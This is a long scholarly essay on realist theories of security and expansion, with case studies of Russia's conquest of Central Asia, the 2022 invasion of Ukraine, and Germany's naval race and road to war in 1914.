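The formula also clarifies Mearsheimer's point about the future. Suppose that r is 1 percent, and that the state thinks h is equally likely to be 4 percent or 16 percent. It would take one province if it knew that h was 4 percent, and three if it knew that h was 16 percent. Under uncertainty, it minimizes its expected danger by planning for the average, 10 percent, and taking about 2.2 provinces. Uncertainty about rivals can thus justify a larger margin of safety, as Mearsheimer says, but the margin is still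 finite. His argument supports expansion without limit only if r is also close to zero.

### How much resistance expansion provokes

Mearsheimer has a good reason to think that r is often small. Balancing is expensive and dangerous, so every threatened state would like to leave it to another state, a practice called buck-passing. France and Austria each assumed that the other could deal with Prussia alone, and Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. In 1939 Stalin left Britain and France to contain Germany. France fell the next year, and the Soviet Union had to face Hitler without a major ally on the continent.

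Resistance that forms slowly can still be devastating. Waltz observes that German leaders before both world wars hoped a united opposition would not form, and both times they were wrong. A state that has taken several provinces without trouble can easily mistake its neighbors' slowness to unite for a sign that expansion is safe.

Mearsheimer also cites a count in which the side that started a war won about 60 percent of the time. Lindley and Schildkraut find a similar overall figure but a steep decline. Initiators won 55 percent of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, but only 43 percent of the 47 wars since 1900 and 33 percent of the 23 since 1945. These figures imply that initiators won a little over 70 percent before 1900. Governments did not start fewer wars as the initiators' win rate fell, which Lindley and Schildkraut take as a sign that miscalculation is increasing.

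Neither count measures r. A state can win a war and still alarm everyone around it, and the counts include only wars that some government chose to start, presumably when it thought its chances were good. Winning repeatedly is also much harder than winning once. If a state had a 60 percent chance of winning each war and the results were independent, it would win three in a row only 22 percent of the time.

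Mearsheimer counts five attempts to dominate a region since 1800, by Napoleonic France, Germany under the Kaiser, Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and the United States. Only the American one succeeded. An earlier list of his also included Charles V, Philip II of Spain and Louis XIV, which would make the record one success in eight. Mearsheimer admits that one in five is not impressive, but he denies that the losers were irrational. In his view, they took a calculated risk, and some came close to winning.

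The E-International Relations essay objects that this confuses being a hegemon with trying to become one. A hegemon is very safe, but a government has to ask whether trying to become one will make it more likely to survive. This seems right, and an agent that puts safety first would have to ask the same question. The essay overstates the penalty for failure when it describes all the losers as destroyed. France kept its independence in 1815, although Germany and Japan both ended the Second World War under foreign occupation.

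The American success also owed a lot to circumstances. No neighbor in North America was strong enough to stop the United States, and the European powers were busy with one another. In 1803 Napoleon sold the United States the Louisiana territory, doubling the country's size, because the sale improved France's position in Europe. The risk of provoking other states with each territorial gain was then probably about as low as it has ever been for a rising great power.

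China would not be so lucky. Mearsheimer predicts in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, that a growing China will try to dominate Asia, and that India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Russia and Vietnam will mostly join the United States to contain it. He therefore expects r to be large. If it is, trying to dominate Asia may well leave China less safe, and his assumption that states are rational should lead him to expect restraint. China's nuclear weapons also reduce h, because they deter invasion without any new territory.

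Fiammenghi offers a way to reconcile the two schools by dropping the assumption that resistance rises steadily. He argues that a growing state at first becomes safer, because it deters enemies and attracts allies. Past a certain point, its allies begin to fear its control over them, neutral states choose the other side, and each further gain makes it less safe. But if it keeps growing, it eventually becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat. Other states then bandwagon, and its safety rises again.

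Fiammenghi uses a study of European land powers by Jack Levy and William Thompson to estimate that the dangerous stretch begins when a state has about a third of the system's military resources. In theory it ends at 50 percent, when the state matches all the others combined, but he puts the end nearer 45 percent because alliances are hard to run. He thinks France was safer around 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, than in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe. He argues that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War because the Soviet Union's sudden collapse had left American power above the upper threshold.

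Fiammenghi acknowledges that the percentages are rough, but the shape of the curve implies that a state with 40 percent of the military resources can become safer either by giving some up or by taking more. A government that considers only small steps would stop at around a third, because the next step makes it less safe. One that looks further ahead might keep expanding through the range where it is less safe, if it thought it could do so quickly enough or before its rivals noticed.

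### Whether security seekers need to fear one another

Schweller asks why states would feel threatened in a world where all of them wanted only to survive. He says the concept of security would be meaningless in a world that had never experienced crime. Waltz thinks competition would continue anyway, because each state would still see the others' weapons and prepare against them. Mearsheimer largely accepts Schweller's point, but replies that some chance that another state is, or will become, aggressive is enough to make states feel threatened.

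The contagion model described earlier supports Mearsheimer's reply. If there were no greedy states and everyone knew it, no state would have a reason to arm first. But in the model, one greedy state in 80 was enough to make all of them arm when the nervous states differed only slightly from one another. Schweller is therefore right about a world known to have no greedy states, but no government has ever had grounds to believe it lived in such a world.

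Snyder sees the opposite problem in Mearsheimer's theory. If every great power is looking for chances to expand, its neighbors are right to fear it, and little of the security dilemma remains. A country that loses a province is unlikely to care that the invader wanted only to be safe, but the motive still matters for preventing the next invasion, because a state seeking security might give up expansion if it had another way to protect itself.

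Kydd argued in 1997 that states seeking only security can usually recognize one another. They can make gestures that a greedy state would be unwilling to make, and outsiders can learn a good deal from a country's open political debates. The E-International Relations essay gives the example of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who went to Jerusalem in 1977 although the visit was unpopular at home. He would have looked foolish if Israel had not responded, and he was risking his career and possibly his life. Mearsheimer's usual answer, that leaders can easily lie about their intentions, doesn't apply to a gesture like this. A better answer is that the next leader may want something different, though in Sadat's case the peace treaty survived his assassination in 1981.

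A gesture can also reassure a state that isn't certain what it means, as long as the state's fear that its neighbor will arm falls below the level the state tolerates. A safety-first agent tolerates no such fear, so it is much harder to reassure.

Rosato is much less hopeful than Kydd and thinks that great powers never escape the dilemma. He argues that the structure of the system explains their behavior better than offense-defense theory does. If he is right, reassuring gestures and better fortifications would do little to help them escape. But he claims that great powers compete for the means to security, which they can do by building missiles or recruiting allies as well as by seizing land. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, likewise describes great-power competition as endemic over the past 226 years. A defensive realist can accept both claims and still deny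 that a sensible state would try to conquer its region.

Glaser's 1995 essay "Realists as Optimists," which he recalls in Foreign Affairs, uses Waltz's own picture of anarchy to argue for cooperation and even unilateral restraint. Both restraint and competition are gambles. Suppose a state has 120 tanks and its neighbor has 100. If the state buys 20 more and the frightened neighbor buys 60, the state has spent money and gone from 20 tanks ahead to 20 behind.

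Mearsheimer replies that if aggression always defeated itself, rational states would have given it up, and there would be hardly any security competition to explain. Defensive realists answer that leaders often misjudge their situation or give in to domestic pressure. Snyder thinks Mearsheimer missed a stronger reply, which is that doing nothing is also risky. A state that fails to arm against a greedy rival may lose far more than it would have in an arms race. Glaser would agree this is sometimes true, but he would want a government to weigh that risk against the risk of provoking others.

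Most of this debate concerns uncertainty about intentions. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) shows that states may arm heavily even without such uncertainty. In his model, two states with no secrets from each other choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Each needs enough weapons to make an attack unprofitable, and weapons also bring leverage in disputes that never lead to war. Both would be better off with fewer, but nobody could enforce an agreement to disarm completely, so better information would not end the arming. The limit on arming depends on military technology and on how much each state would gain by controlling the other's policies, so two states that want similar things need relatively few weapons to deter each other.

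### Which states die

Realists of both schools write a great deal about survival, but for a long time nobody systematically studied how often states fail to survive. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) did so for the period since 1816. In her book *State Death*, Fazal notes that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist.

Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can credibly promise to, because either might later gain by breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A rival seeking security may therefore take over a country that threatened neither side.

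Fazal also finds that power is only weakly related to survival. This counts against Mearsheimer's advice that power is the best protection, and against any simple version of Waltz's view that weakness invites attack. It does not refute either theory, because both mainly concern great powers and most of the states in her data are much smaller. A strong state may also expose itself to dangers that a weak state in a quiet region never faces. But the finding does suggest that location can matter as much as strength.

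Her data also allow a rough estimate of h. If half the states that existed in 1816 had died at a steady rate by 1945, the average yearly risk would have been about 0.5 percent. In the formula, a state gains by expanding only if r is smaller than h, so for an average state each province would have to add less than half a percentage point of provoked risk. This calculation is crude because some of those states disappeared through peaceful unification, and because a buffer state faced a much higher risk than the average but was usually too weak to expand.

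Since 1945, violent state death has almost ceased. Fazal attributes much of the change to a new norm against conquest, though nuclear weapons and American power may also have contributed. Such a norm lowers h, because fewer states attempt conquest, and it raises r if other countries punish those that do. Both effects make expansion a worse way to become safe than it was in the nineteenth century.

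## Russia's search for a safe frontier: Central Asia in 1864 and Ukraine in 2022

In November 1864 the Russian foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, sent his ambassadors in Europe a circular explaining why Russian troops kept moving south into Central Asia. He wrote it mainly to reassure Britain, which ruled India. The circular is an unusually plain account of how a search for safety can lead from one conquest to the next.

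The Duke of Argyll went through Gorchakov's argument point by point in an 1885 speech to the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard. Gorchakov began with a settled state whose nomadic neighbors raid it. If the state sends a punitive expedition and then withdraws, the nomads take the withdrawal for weakness and raid again, so it has to stay and subdue them. Once they live peacefully, they become a target for raiders further out, and the state has to subdue those raiders as well. Gorchakov wrote that the United States, France, Holland and England had all expanded this way, "less by ambition than by imperious necessity," and that the greatest difficulty was to know when to stop. The historian Alexander Morrison (2014), in *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865*, prefers to translate the French as "how to stop."

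Gorchakov offered a rule for where Russian expansion should stop. He argued that nomads were the worst neighbors because nobody could catch or punish them, whereas a government could deal with farmers and traders who were attached to their land. In his view, the frontier should therefore take in the nomads and stop where settled life began. Russian troops had just reached the settled part of Kokand, a khanate with farms and large towns, and he wrote that they must stop there. Seven months later they captured Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia.

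### From the steppe to Afghanistan

Russia had a real problem on the steppe, which it had partly created. In 1853 and 1854 it established two forts, Perovskii in the west and Vernoe in the east, with more than 1,000 kilometers of poorly known country between them. In a second article, *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?*, Morrison (2014) argues that the western line stood in the worst possible place, halfway between the Russian farms to the north and the oases to the south. By 1861 the steppe forts cost up to 700,000 silver roubles a year, while the tax on the nomads' tents brought in no more than 200,000. Officials wanted to join the two lines further south, where the garrisons could get grain and timber.

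Each place they took gave them a reason to take another.

| Date | What Russia took | What officials then found wrong with the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | Aq Masjid, renamed Fort Perovskii | Little local grain or timber, and a wide gap to the eastern line |
| June 1864 | Aulie-Ata and the town of Turkestan | The only road between them ran through Chimkent, which Kokand held |
| September 1864 | Chimkent | Tashkent, 120 kilometers away, had a Kokandi garrison, and the emir of Bukhara might seize it |
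| June 1865 | Tashkent | The city could not live from its own resources, and its fall helped provoke Bukhara into war |

Russia took Samarkand in 1868 and Khiva in 1873. In 1875 and 1876 it conquered what remained of Kokand, the orderly neighbor at whose border Gorchakov had said Russia would stop. It annexed Merv in 1884, which brought it close to Afghanistan and so to the approaches to India.

All this time, ministers in St. Petersburg were looking for a place to stop. As Morrison shows, they believed that military surveyors could find a "natural" frontier in the landscape. They first chose the crest of the Qara-Tau mountains, about which they knew very little, and planned to move the frontier to the River Arys later. Gorchakov accepted Chimkent as a point on the river line because he mistakenly thought the town was on the Russian side. The war minister, Dmitri Miliutin, then pointed out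 that troops who use a river valley as their road must control both banks, so the border would have to run beyond the river. He hoped there might be a ridge between Chimkent and Tashkent, and left the general on the spot to find it.

*Inadvertent Expansion*, a book about conquests that governments did not order, describes a joint memorandum from late 1864 in which the ministers Gorchakov and Miliutin warned that every conquest lengthened the frontier, required more soldiers and money, and weakened Russia. The book adds that they recommended stopping at Chimkent.

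A state can lengthen its frontier without becoming weaker. If a roughly round country quadruples its area, its border only doubles, so it has half as much border to defend per square mile. New land can support its own defense if it supplies enough taxes and recruits, but the steppe supplied nowhere near enough. The Oxford Centre for Global History's *Alexander Morrison, 'The Russian Conquest of Central Asia'* estimates that the whole conquest added 1.5 million square miles and at least 6 million people, or about four people per square mile.

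The southward advance ended at Panjdeh, an oasis on the edge of Afghanistan. Britain and Russia had agreed in 1873 to treat all land the Afghan ruler governed as Afghan, according to a paper from the St Petersburg International Conference of Afghan Studies, but much of the region was still unexplored. In spring 1885, a large Russian force defeated five hundred Afghan soldiers and annexed the oasis, which nearly started a war with Britain (Encyclopaedia Iranica, *Herat vii*). Nikolay Giers, by then the foreign minister, worked for a settlement, and the government stopped its troops from going further. The two powers signed a protocol in London that September, and their commissioners finished marking the border in 1887.

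Russia did stop here. It had not lost a battle, but going further would probably have meant war with a great power. Neither the rivers nor Kokand's farms and towns had stopped it. Even afterwards, Morrison writes, many Russian officers thought the truly natural frontier lay further on, in the Hindu Kush.

Russia had also given land back a few years earlier. In 1871 the governor-general of Turkestan, Konstantin von Kaufman, ordered the occupation of the Ili valley in western China without permission, after a rebellion had driven out the Chinese authorities. His general declared the valley annexed "in perpetuity." By 1878 a Chinese army had put down the rebellion nearly everywhere else in the region, and China was willing to fight for Ili. Russia returned most of the valley in 1881. *Inadvertent Expansion* compares this with Tashkent, which another officer had taken without permission and many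 of the same leaders had decided to keep. Kokand was weak and Britain declined to help it, so Russia could keep Tashkent with much less risk of provoking a war than if it had kept Ili.

### Necessity, ambition and honor

Conquest was an "imperious necessity," in Gorchakov's phrase, only if Russia refused to retreat, and he did not defend that assumption. In 1859 an official named Artsimovich had proposed pulling back to the edge of Russian settlement. He wrote that the steppe brought the state "obvious harm" and claimed that almost everyone who had helped to administer the region agreed with him. Morrison concludes that Russia could have escaped its supply problem by retreating or by advancing, and that it ruled out retreat for the sake of prestige.

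Kokand had itself expanded across the steppe and taxed nomads whom Russia regarded as its subjects. But one of Kokand's officials recalled advising its ruler in March 1864 to send a peace embassy, and later that year he discussed a border with the Russian commander. Neither attempt succeeded. Morrison doubts that the Russians would have kept an agreement, since they did not think Kokand had any legitimate say in where the frontier ran.

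Many historians have blamed the conquest on the commander, Mikhail Cherniaev. An exchange of messages between St. Petersburg and the front took at least two months. Cherniaev wrote that he had decided to take Chimkent "on my own responsibility," and he attacked Tashkent twice although ministers had decided not to include it in the empire. *Inadvertent Expansion* therefore treats both conquests as his own work.

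Morrison thinks this excuses the ministers too easily. Miliutin's plans of January 1864 already named Chimkent as a point on the future frontier. In February 1865 Cherniaev's superior told him to help turn Tashkent into a vassal state independent of Kokand, which he could hardly do while a Kokandi garrison held the city. On this view, Cherniaev determined when Russia advanced but not in which direction. Morrison's argument seems stronger, at least for Chimkent. Either way, the tsar called both conquests glorious and kept them, and he complained only about the failed first assault on Tashkent. A government that keeps whatever its officers win and disowns only their defeats will expand even if its ministers sincerely want to stop.

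Steinwedel (2023), reviewing Morrison's later book *The Russian Conquest of Central Asia*, reports that Morrison puts the greatest weight on prestige. Russian officers and officials cared above all about their country's dignity as a great power, and would not let Central Asian rulers insult it. Prestige also had a military use. Miliutin wrote that Russia's position in Asia depended less on its few troops than on "moral authority." Cherniaev took Tashkent with fewer than 2,000 men against a force of about 30,000. An army that small relies on its reputation, so a retreat could be dangerous as well as humiliating. But by this reasoning, Russia had grounds to stay after any victory and to attack again after any defeat.

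Many people in Britain thought the circular was a lie, but Argyll disagreed. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that it gave Russia's ambassadors something to say if asked awkward questions, and that it contained principles but no pledges. Since only Russia would judge which neighbors were orderly enough to leave alone, those principles allowed nearly everything it did later. Argyll still thought Britain should rely on its own strength to defend India, whether or not it could trust Russia, which seems sensible. Although it did not protect Kokand, Gorchakov's promise of restraint was probably sincere, because three weeks before the circular he had written in an internal memorandum that Russia was firmly resolved to occupy no more land.

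Russian officials also chose their reasons to suit their listeners. In 1863 Miliutin failed to persuade Gorchakov that the needs of the frontier justified an advance. He then argued that advancing would let Russia threaten British India, and Gorchakov agreed. Morrison found that the two men left out the argument about India when they took their proposal to the tsar.

### NATO enlargement and the invasion of Ukraine

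On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine. It had massed more than 100,000 troops on the border and demanded that NATO, the American-led military alliance, reduce its presence in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had kept a belt of satellite states there after 1945, and most of them had since joined NATO. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999. Seven more countries joined in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union.

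Mearsheimer has argued since 2014, when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, that Western governments were mainly responsible for the conflict. In 2008 NATO announced that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, without giving a date. Ukraine shares an approximately 1,500-mile border with Russia, and German armies crossed its plains in both world wars. Mearsheimer argues that no great power would accept a rival's alliance in such a place, and that the United States would not let China form one with Canada or Mexico. NATO's leaders may have regarded the alliance as purely defensive, but he thinks the Russian leaders' view of it was what mattered. By this reasoning, the 2008 announcement was a particularly bad compromise, because it gave Russia a reason to act without protecting Ukraine in the meantime.

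E-International Relations' *Dissecting the Realist Argument for Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* describes the invasion, on the realist view, as pre-emptive. Preventive is the better word, since nobody was about to attack Russia. NATO's standing force in Poland and the Baltic states was four battlegroups with roughly 5,000 soldiers in total, sent only after Russia seized Crimea. Russia had about twenty times as many soldiers around Ukraine, and it also had thousands of nuclear weapons. Ukraine was also far from joining NATO. New members need the consent of every existing one, and in 2008 Germany and France had opposed even a formal plan for Ukraine's membership. Mearsheimer replies that the United States was arming and training Ukraine's forces and so making the country a member in all but name. That fairly describes a trend Russia disliked, but the trend fell well short of threatening Russia's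 survival.

Mearsheimer's account also gives little weight to the fears of the countries that joined NATO. Czechoslovak, Hungarian and Polish officials began to signal interest in membership in 1990, before the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Baltic states declared it their goal in 1993. All of these countries had recent experience of rule from Moscow. Lambert-Deslandes (2022), in *Balancing, Bandwagoning And Power Maximization*, argues that these fears helped drive enlargement, together with an American wish to gain from Russia's weakness. The second motive fits Mearsheimer's general theory that great powers take advantage of weak rivals, so he should have expected something like enlargement, yet he treats it as a blunder.

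NATO therefore faced a security dilemma of its own. Refusing the applicants would leave them exposed to Russia, which they had good reason to fear, but admitting them might alarm Russia. Scholars disagree about how much alarm enlargement caused. Lambert-Deslandes cites Kydd's finding that enlargement created distrust because each side was unsure what the other wanted, and Kimberly Marten's finding that the tension began earlier, with Russia's decline.

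Putin's statements fit Mearsheimer's argument only in part. He complained about NATO at length, including on the morning of the invasion. But he also wrote in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and three days before the invasion he said that Communist Russia had created modern Ukraine. In June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. A government that wants its neighbor's territory because it considers that land rightfully its own is greedy in Glaser's sense, and promises about NATO would not satisfy it.

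### How much a claim of insecurity proves

Governments that invade their neighbors nearly always say that they were in danger. Suppose that 95 percent of security seekers would say so, and 90 percent of greedy states, because the excuse is cheap. An observer who starts with even odds should then raise the probability that the invader is a security seeker from 50 percent to only 51. (These numbers are invented, and so are those in the next paragraph.)

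An invader's response to an offer is better evidence of its motives. Suppose the neighbor offers to remove the supposed threat without giving up any land. Perhaps 60 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of greedy states would accept. The other security seekers would refuse because they doubted the promise would last. Acceptance should then raise the probability that the invader is a security seeker from 50 percent to 75, and refusal should lower it to 33.

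In March 2022, Ukrainian negotiators in Istanbul offered permanent neutrality in return for guarantees from other powers. The two sides could not agree on the size of Ukraine's army or on whether Russia could block outside help, among other things, and participants have given conflicting accounts of why the talks failed. Russia's interest in neutrality somewhat supports Mearsheimer's argument. But that September Putin declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of Russia, which went far beyond keeping Ukraine out of an alliance.

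A leader who claims to be insecure may also mean his own security rather than his country's. One explanation that E-International Relations lists is that Putin feared losing power. That fear may be real, but a neighbor cannot relieve it by disarming or staying neutral, because a prosperous democracy next door might frighten an autocrat more than an army would.

The evidence suggests mixed motives. NATO enlargement probably made Russian leaders more hostile and more fearful, and it may have affected when they acted. But it does not adequately explain either the attempt to take the capital of a country that posed so little military danger or the later annexations.

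### A longer border with NATO

If Russia invaded to keep NATO at a distance, the policy backfired in the north. About a quarter of Finns wanted to join the alliance before the war, and by May 2022 about three-quarters did. Finland joined in April 2023, and its border with Russia, about 1,340 kilometers long, more than doubled the land frontier between Russia and NATO. Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances for some two centuries, joined in March 2024. NATO members now hold nearly the whole Baltic coast. NATO also increased its eastern battlegroups from four to eight in 2022, and in 2025 its members agreed to raise military spending sharply over the following decade.

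Putin said in May 2022 that Finland and Sweden's membership in NATO posed no direct threat to Russia, although he would respond if NATO placed military infrastructure there. Russia then moved troops away from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine. It probably would not have done this if it had thought any NATO neighbor was a mortal danger. Mearsheimer could reply that Ukraine matters more to Russia than Finland does, because of its size, its position and the naval base in Crimea. That is true, but it implies that NATO's presence on the border was tolerable in itself.

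Even if the war keeps Ukraine out of NATO permanently, it has caused enormous Russian casualties and left Russia facing a hostile, heavily armed Ukraine and a stronger NATO on its other borders. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv in 2022 because Ukrainian soldiers stopped them, so their retreat does not show that Russia had set its own limit on expansion.

Crimea is a modern example of the problem in Gorchakov's table of conquests. When Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, Putin said that he did not want to find NATO's navy in Sevastopol, Crimea's main port. But Crimea had no land connection to Russia, and after the annexation Ukraine blocked the canal that had brought most of the peninsula's fresh water from the Dnieper River. Russia built a bridge to Crimea, which then also needed guarding. In the first days of the 2022 invasion, Russian troops seized the canal, and they later took a strip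 of southern Ukraine that joined Crimea to Russia by land. To hold that strip, Russia had to defend a new front line, hundreds of kilometers long, against the Ukrainian army.

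## Germany before 1914: the naval race and the fear of Russia

Unlike Russia, which expanded against weak neighbors in Central Asia, Germany before 1914 challenged strong powers. It built a battle fleet against Britain, the leading sea power, and in July 1914 it risked a European war partly because its leaders feared how strong the Russian army would be by 1917.

### Tirpitz's risk fleet

In 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II put Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office. Germany had a superb army but a modest navy. The military history website Weapons and Warfare quotes Tirpitz as calling Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy." In March 1898 the German parliament passed his first Navy Law, which provided for 19 battleships, 8 smaller ones for coastal defense and 42 cruisers, costing 58 million marks a year until 1905. A second law in 1900 doubled the planned number of battleships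 to 38.

According to another Weapons and Warfare article, Tirpitz thought a German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's would be enough, because he expected the British to attack and believed an attacker needed a third more ships than a defender. The arithmetic doesn't quite work, since a British fleet of 60 would have had more than the 53 or 54 ships it needed to attack 40 German ones. But Tirpitz was relying less on winning than on damaging the British fleet. Even if Britain won, it might lose so many ships that it could no longer protect its empire from France or Russia, and he hoped this risk would deter it from fighting.

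*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) describes the "risk fleet" as a deterrent that was also meant to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire. In Glaser's terms, Germany was both insecure and greedy.

The plan depended on France and Russia remaining Britain's rivals. But Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the naval challenge was bound to turn Britain against Germany and toward France and Russia. The dates only partly support this, because Bönker finds that British naval planners worried mainly about France and Russia until well after 1906. So the German fleet probably did more to sustain the new friendships than to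 create them. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* reports that by 1912 Britain had promised to form an expeditionary force of 150,000 men that could go to France if required, although no treaty obliged Britain to fight.

### Dreadnoughts

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns when most battleships had four. Sandhaus notes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the ship made all earlier battleships obsolete. Most of those were British, so Britain's lead largely disappeared and Germany had a chance to catch up. A German law of 1906 provided for three large ships of the new type a year, and another in 1908 raised the rate to four.

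In 1909 the British suspected that German yards were secretly building ships even faster, while many Germans feared a surprise attack by the Royal Navy. The Admiralty wanted six new ships that year, and ministers who hoped to save money offered four. According to Winston Churchill, one of those ministers, the government finally agreed to eight.

Britain could also afford the race better. The Liberal government raised taxes to pay for ships and pensions, which caused a constitutional crisis, and naval spending rose from about £32 million in 1908 to more than £50 million in 1914. The German government had much more trouble raising new taxes and spent roughly half as much on its navy. When the war began, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four short of two-thirds of the British total.

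Britain had more to lose at sea than Germany did. It imported much of its food and could have starved if it lost control of the sea, while Germany's survival depended mainly on its army. Churchill said in 1912 that a navy was a necessity for Britain but more of a luxury for Germany. Many Germans resented the remark, but it was largely true, and it explains why Britain was so quick to respond to German shipbuilding. That year Churchill also promised two new British ships for every one that Germany added to its existing program, so each additional German ship would have increased Britain's lead by one.

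The two governments discussed naval limits several times, most seriously when Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because the British wanted to keep a clear superiority at a lower price and Tirpitz could block any deal that accepted this. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) uses the race as one example of how hard it is for a state to prove peaceful motives without making itself vulnerable.

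Germany was less safe at the end of the naval race than at the start. In 1898 the British regarded France and Russia as their most likely enemies. By 1914 they had plans to blockade Germany and were on good terms with France and Russia, the two powers Germany expected to fight. The German fleet did not keep Britain out of the war or break the blockade, and for years it had taken money that could have strengthened the army. Bönker denies that the naval race caused the decision to go to war, but he thinks losing the race added to German leaders' panic about their country's future.

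From about 1912 Germany turned back to its army. Laws passed in 1912 and 1913 added well over 100,000 men, paid for in part by a special levy of about a billion marks, about 17 times the yearly cost of Tirpitz's original naval program. Germany had lost the naval race and still did not consider itself safe enough at sea, but it was now speeding up the arms race on land.

### "The sooner the better"

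In 1913 France lengthened its military service from two years to three. Russia's planned Great Program would enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent and its officer corps by 29 percent over four years. French loans helped pay for railways to carry Russian troops toward the German border. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera 1984) argues that Germany's own buildup after 1912 provoked these larger French and Russian buildups, which created the danger that alarmed German leaders in 1914. Russia had other reasons to rearm, including its defeat by Japan in 1905, so German policy was probably only part of the cause.

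Russia's railways threatened Germany's war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Under the plan named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, most of the German army would go through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces, and then travel east by train. If the railways let Russia assemble much faster, its army might reach Berlin before Germany had defeated France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare its defenses or blow up the tunnels and bridges. Germany would therefore attack a neutral country within days of mobilizing, which left diplomats very little time.

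The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in December 1912 that he thought war unavoidable, "and: the sooner the better." After the war Gottlieb von Jagow, who had run the foreign office, recalled Moltke telling him in May 1914 that Germany could still match its enemies but would not be able to in two or three years. According to Jagow, Moltke asked him to provoke a war soon. Jagow had an obvious motive for blaming the army, but Van Evera shows that Moltke said much the same to his Austrian counterpart that month. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether it was worth planting new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. He later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense."

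The opportunity came on June 28, 1914, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, wanted to crush Serbia, which had Russia's support. On July 5 and 6 Germany promised to back Austria whatever happened. Austria declared war on Serbia on July 28, and Russia ordered general mobilization two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France on August 3. Britain entered the war the next day, after German troops crossed into Belgium.

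### A promise that Russia could not make

War is expensive for both a declining state and its rising rival, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and the rising state has every reason to offer one while it is still weak. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the obstacle is a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot bind itself to honor the settlement once it is strong.

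Suppose that two states dispute a region that will be valuable for the next thirty years. The declining state would win a war with a probability of 60 percent today but only 40 percent in three years. A year of full control is worth 1, and a war costs each side 3. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Fearon's.)

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

0.6 × 30 − 3 = 15.

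If it waits, the most its rival can give it for the first three years is the whole region, which is worth 3. After that, the rival will offer only enough to make a war not worth fighting:

0.4 × 27 − 3 = 7.8.

Peace is therefore worth at most 10.8 to the declining state, so it attacks.

Both states would do better if they agreed to give the declining state 55 percent of the region for all thirty years. It would get 16.5 instead of the 15 it could expect from a war, and its rival would get 13.5 instead of 9. But after three years the rival could use its new strength to demand 71 percent instead of 45, and no authority would stop it. The declining state can foresee this, so a promise of 55 percent will not dissuade it from war.

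In Fearon's account, the rising and declining states understand each other, agree about who is stronger, and would both like to avoid the losses of a war. The declining state may fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support the Slavs in the Balkans so forcefully that Austria-Hungary might fall apart. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone knew that once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have to put up with a more aggressive policy.

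One way out is for the rising state to limit its own growth, as Russia might have done by slowing its railway building in Poland. But Russia would then have remained vulnerable to Germany, which had just enlarged its own army and could not credibly promise restraint either.

Fearon finds a similar problem when the thing in dispute is a source of military strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) shows that these problems share the same basic mechanism.

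In the numerical example, the losses from fighting make little difference, because a more destructive war also weakens the declining state's position in later bargaining. The declining state would still attack unless its losses from fighting exceeded 15, or half of everything in dispute. The First World War killed about two million German soldiers and brought down the monarchy, losses that must exceed any such limit. Fearon's reasoning can therefore explain Germany's decision only if its leaders expected a much less destructive war or thought that a strong Russia would be a disaster even in peacetime.

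A safety-first agent whose bad outcome is defeat in war would reason differently. If it attacks now, it has a 40 percent chance of defeat. If it waits, its chance of defeat is 60 percent multiplied by q, the probability that a war comes later. Waiting is therefore safer unless q is more than two-thirds. The agent would also accept a humiliating peace that Fearon's declining state would fight to avoid, provided the peace did not make defeat more likely. But if it believed, like Moltke, that war was unavoidable, it would attack now, however many people the war would kill.

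German leaders had weak grounds for putting q that high. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the foreign office before Jagow, admitted in 1910 that nobody would start a war unless Germany did. In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, the historian Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would become hostile once it had rearmed, but Jervis thinks their fears do not look unreasonable. But a government can reasonably fear a stronger neighbor without being two-thirds sure that the neighbor will attack.

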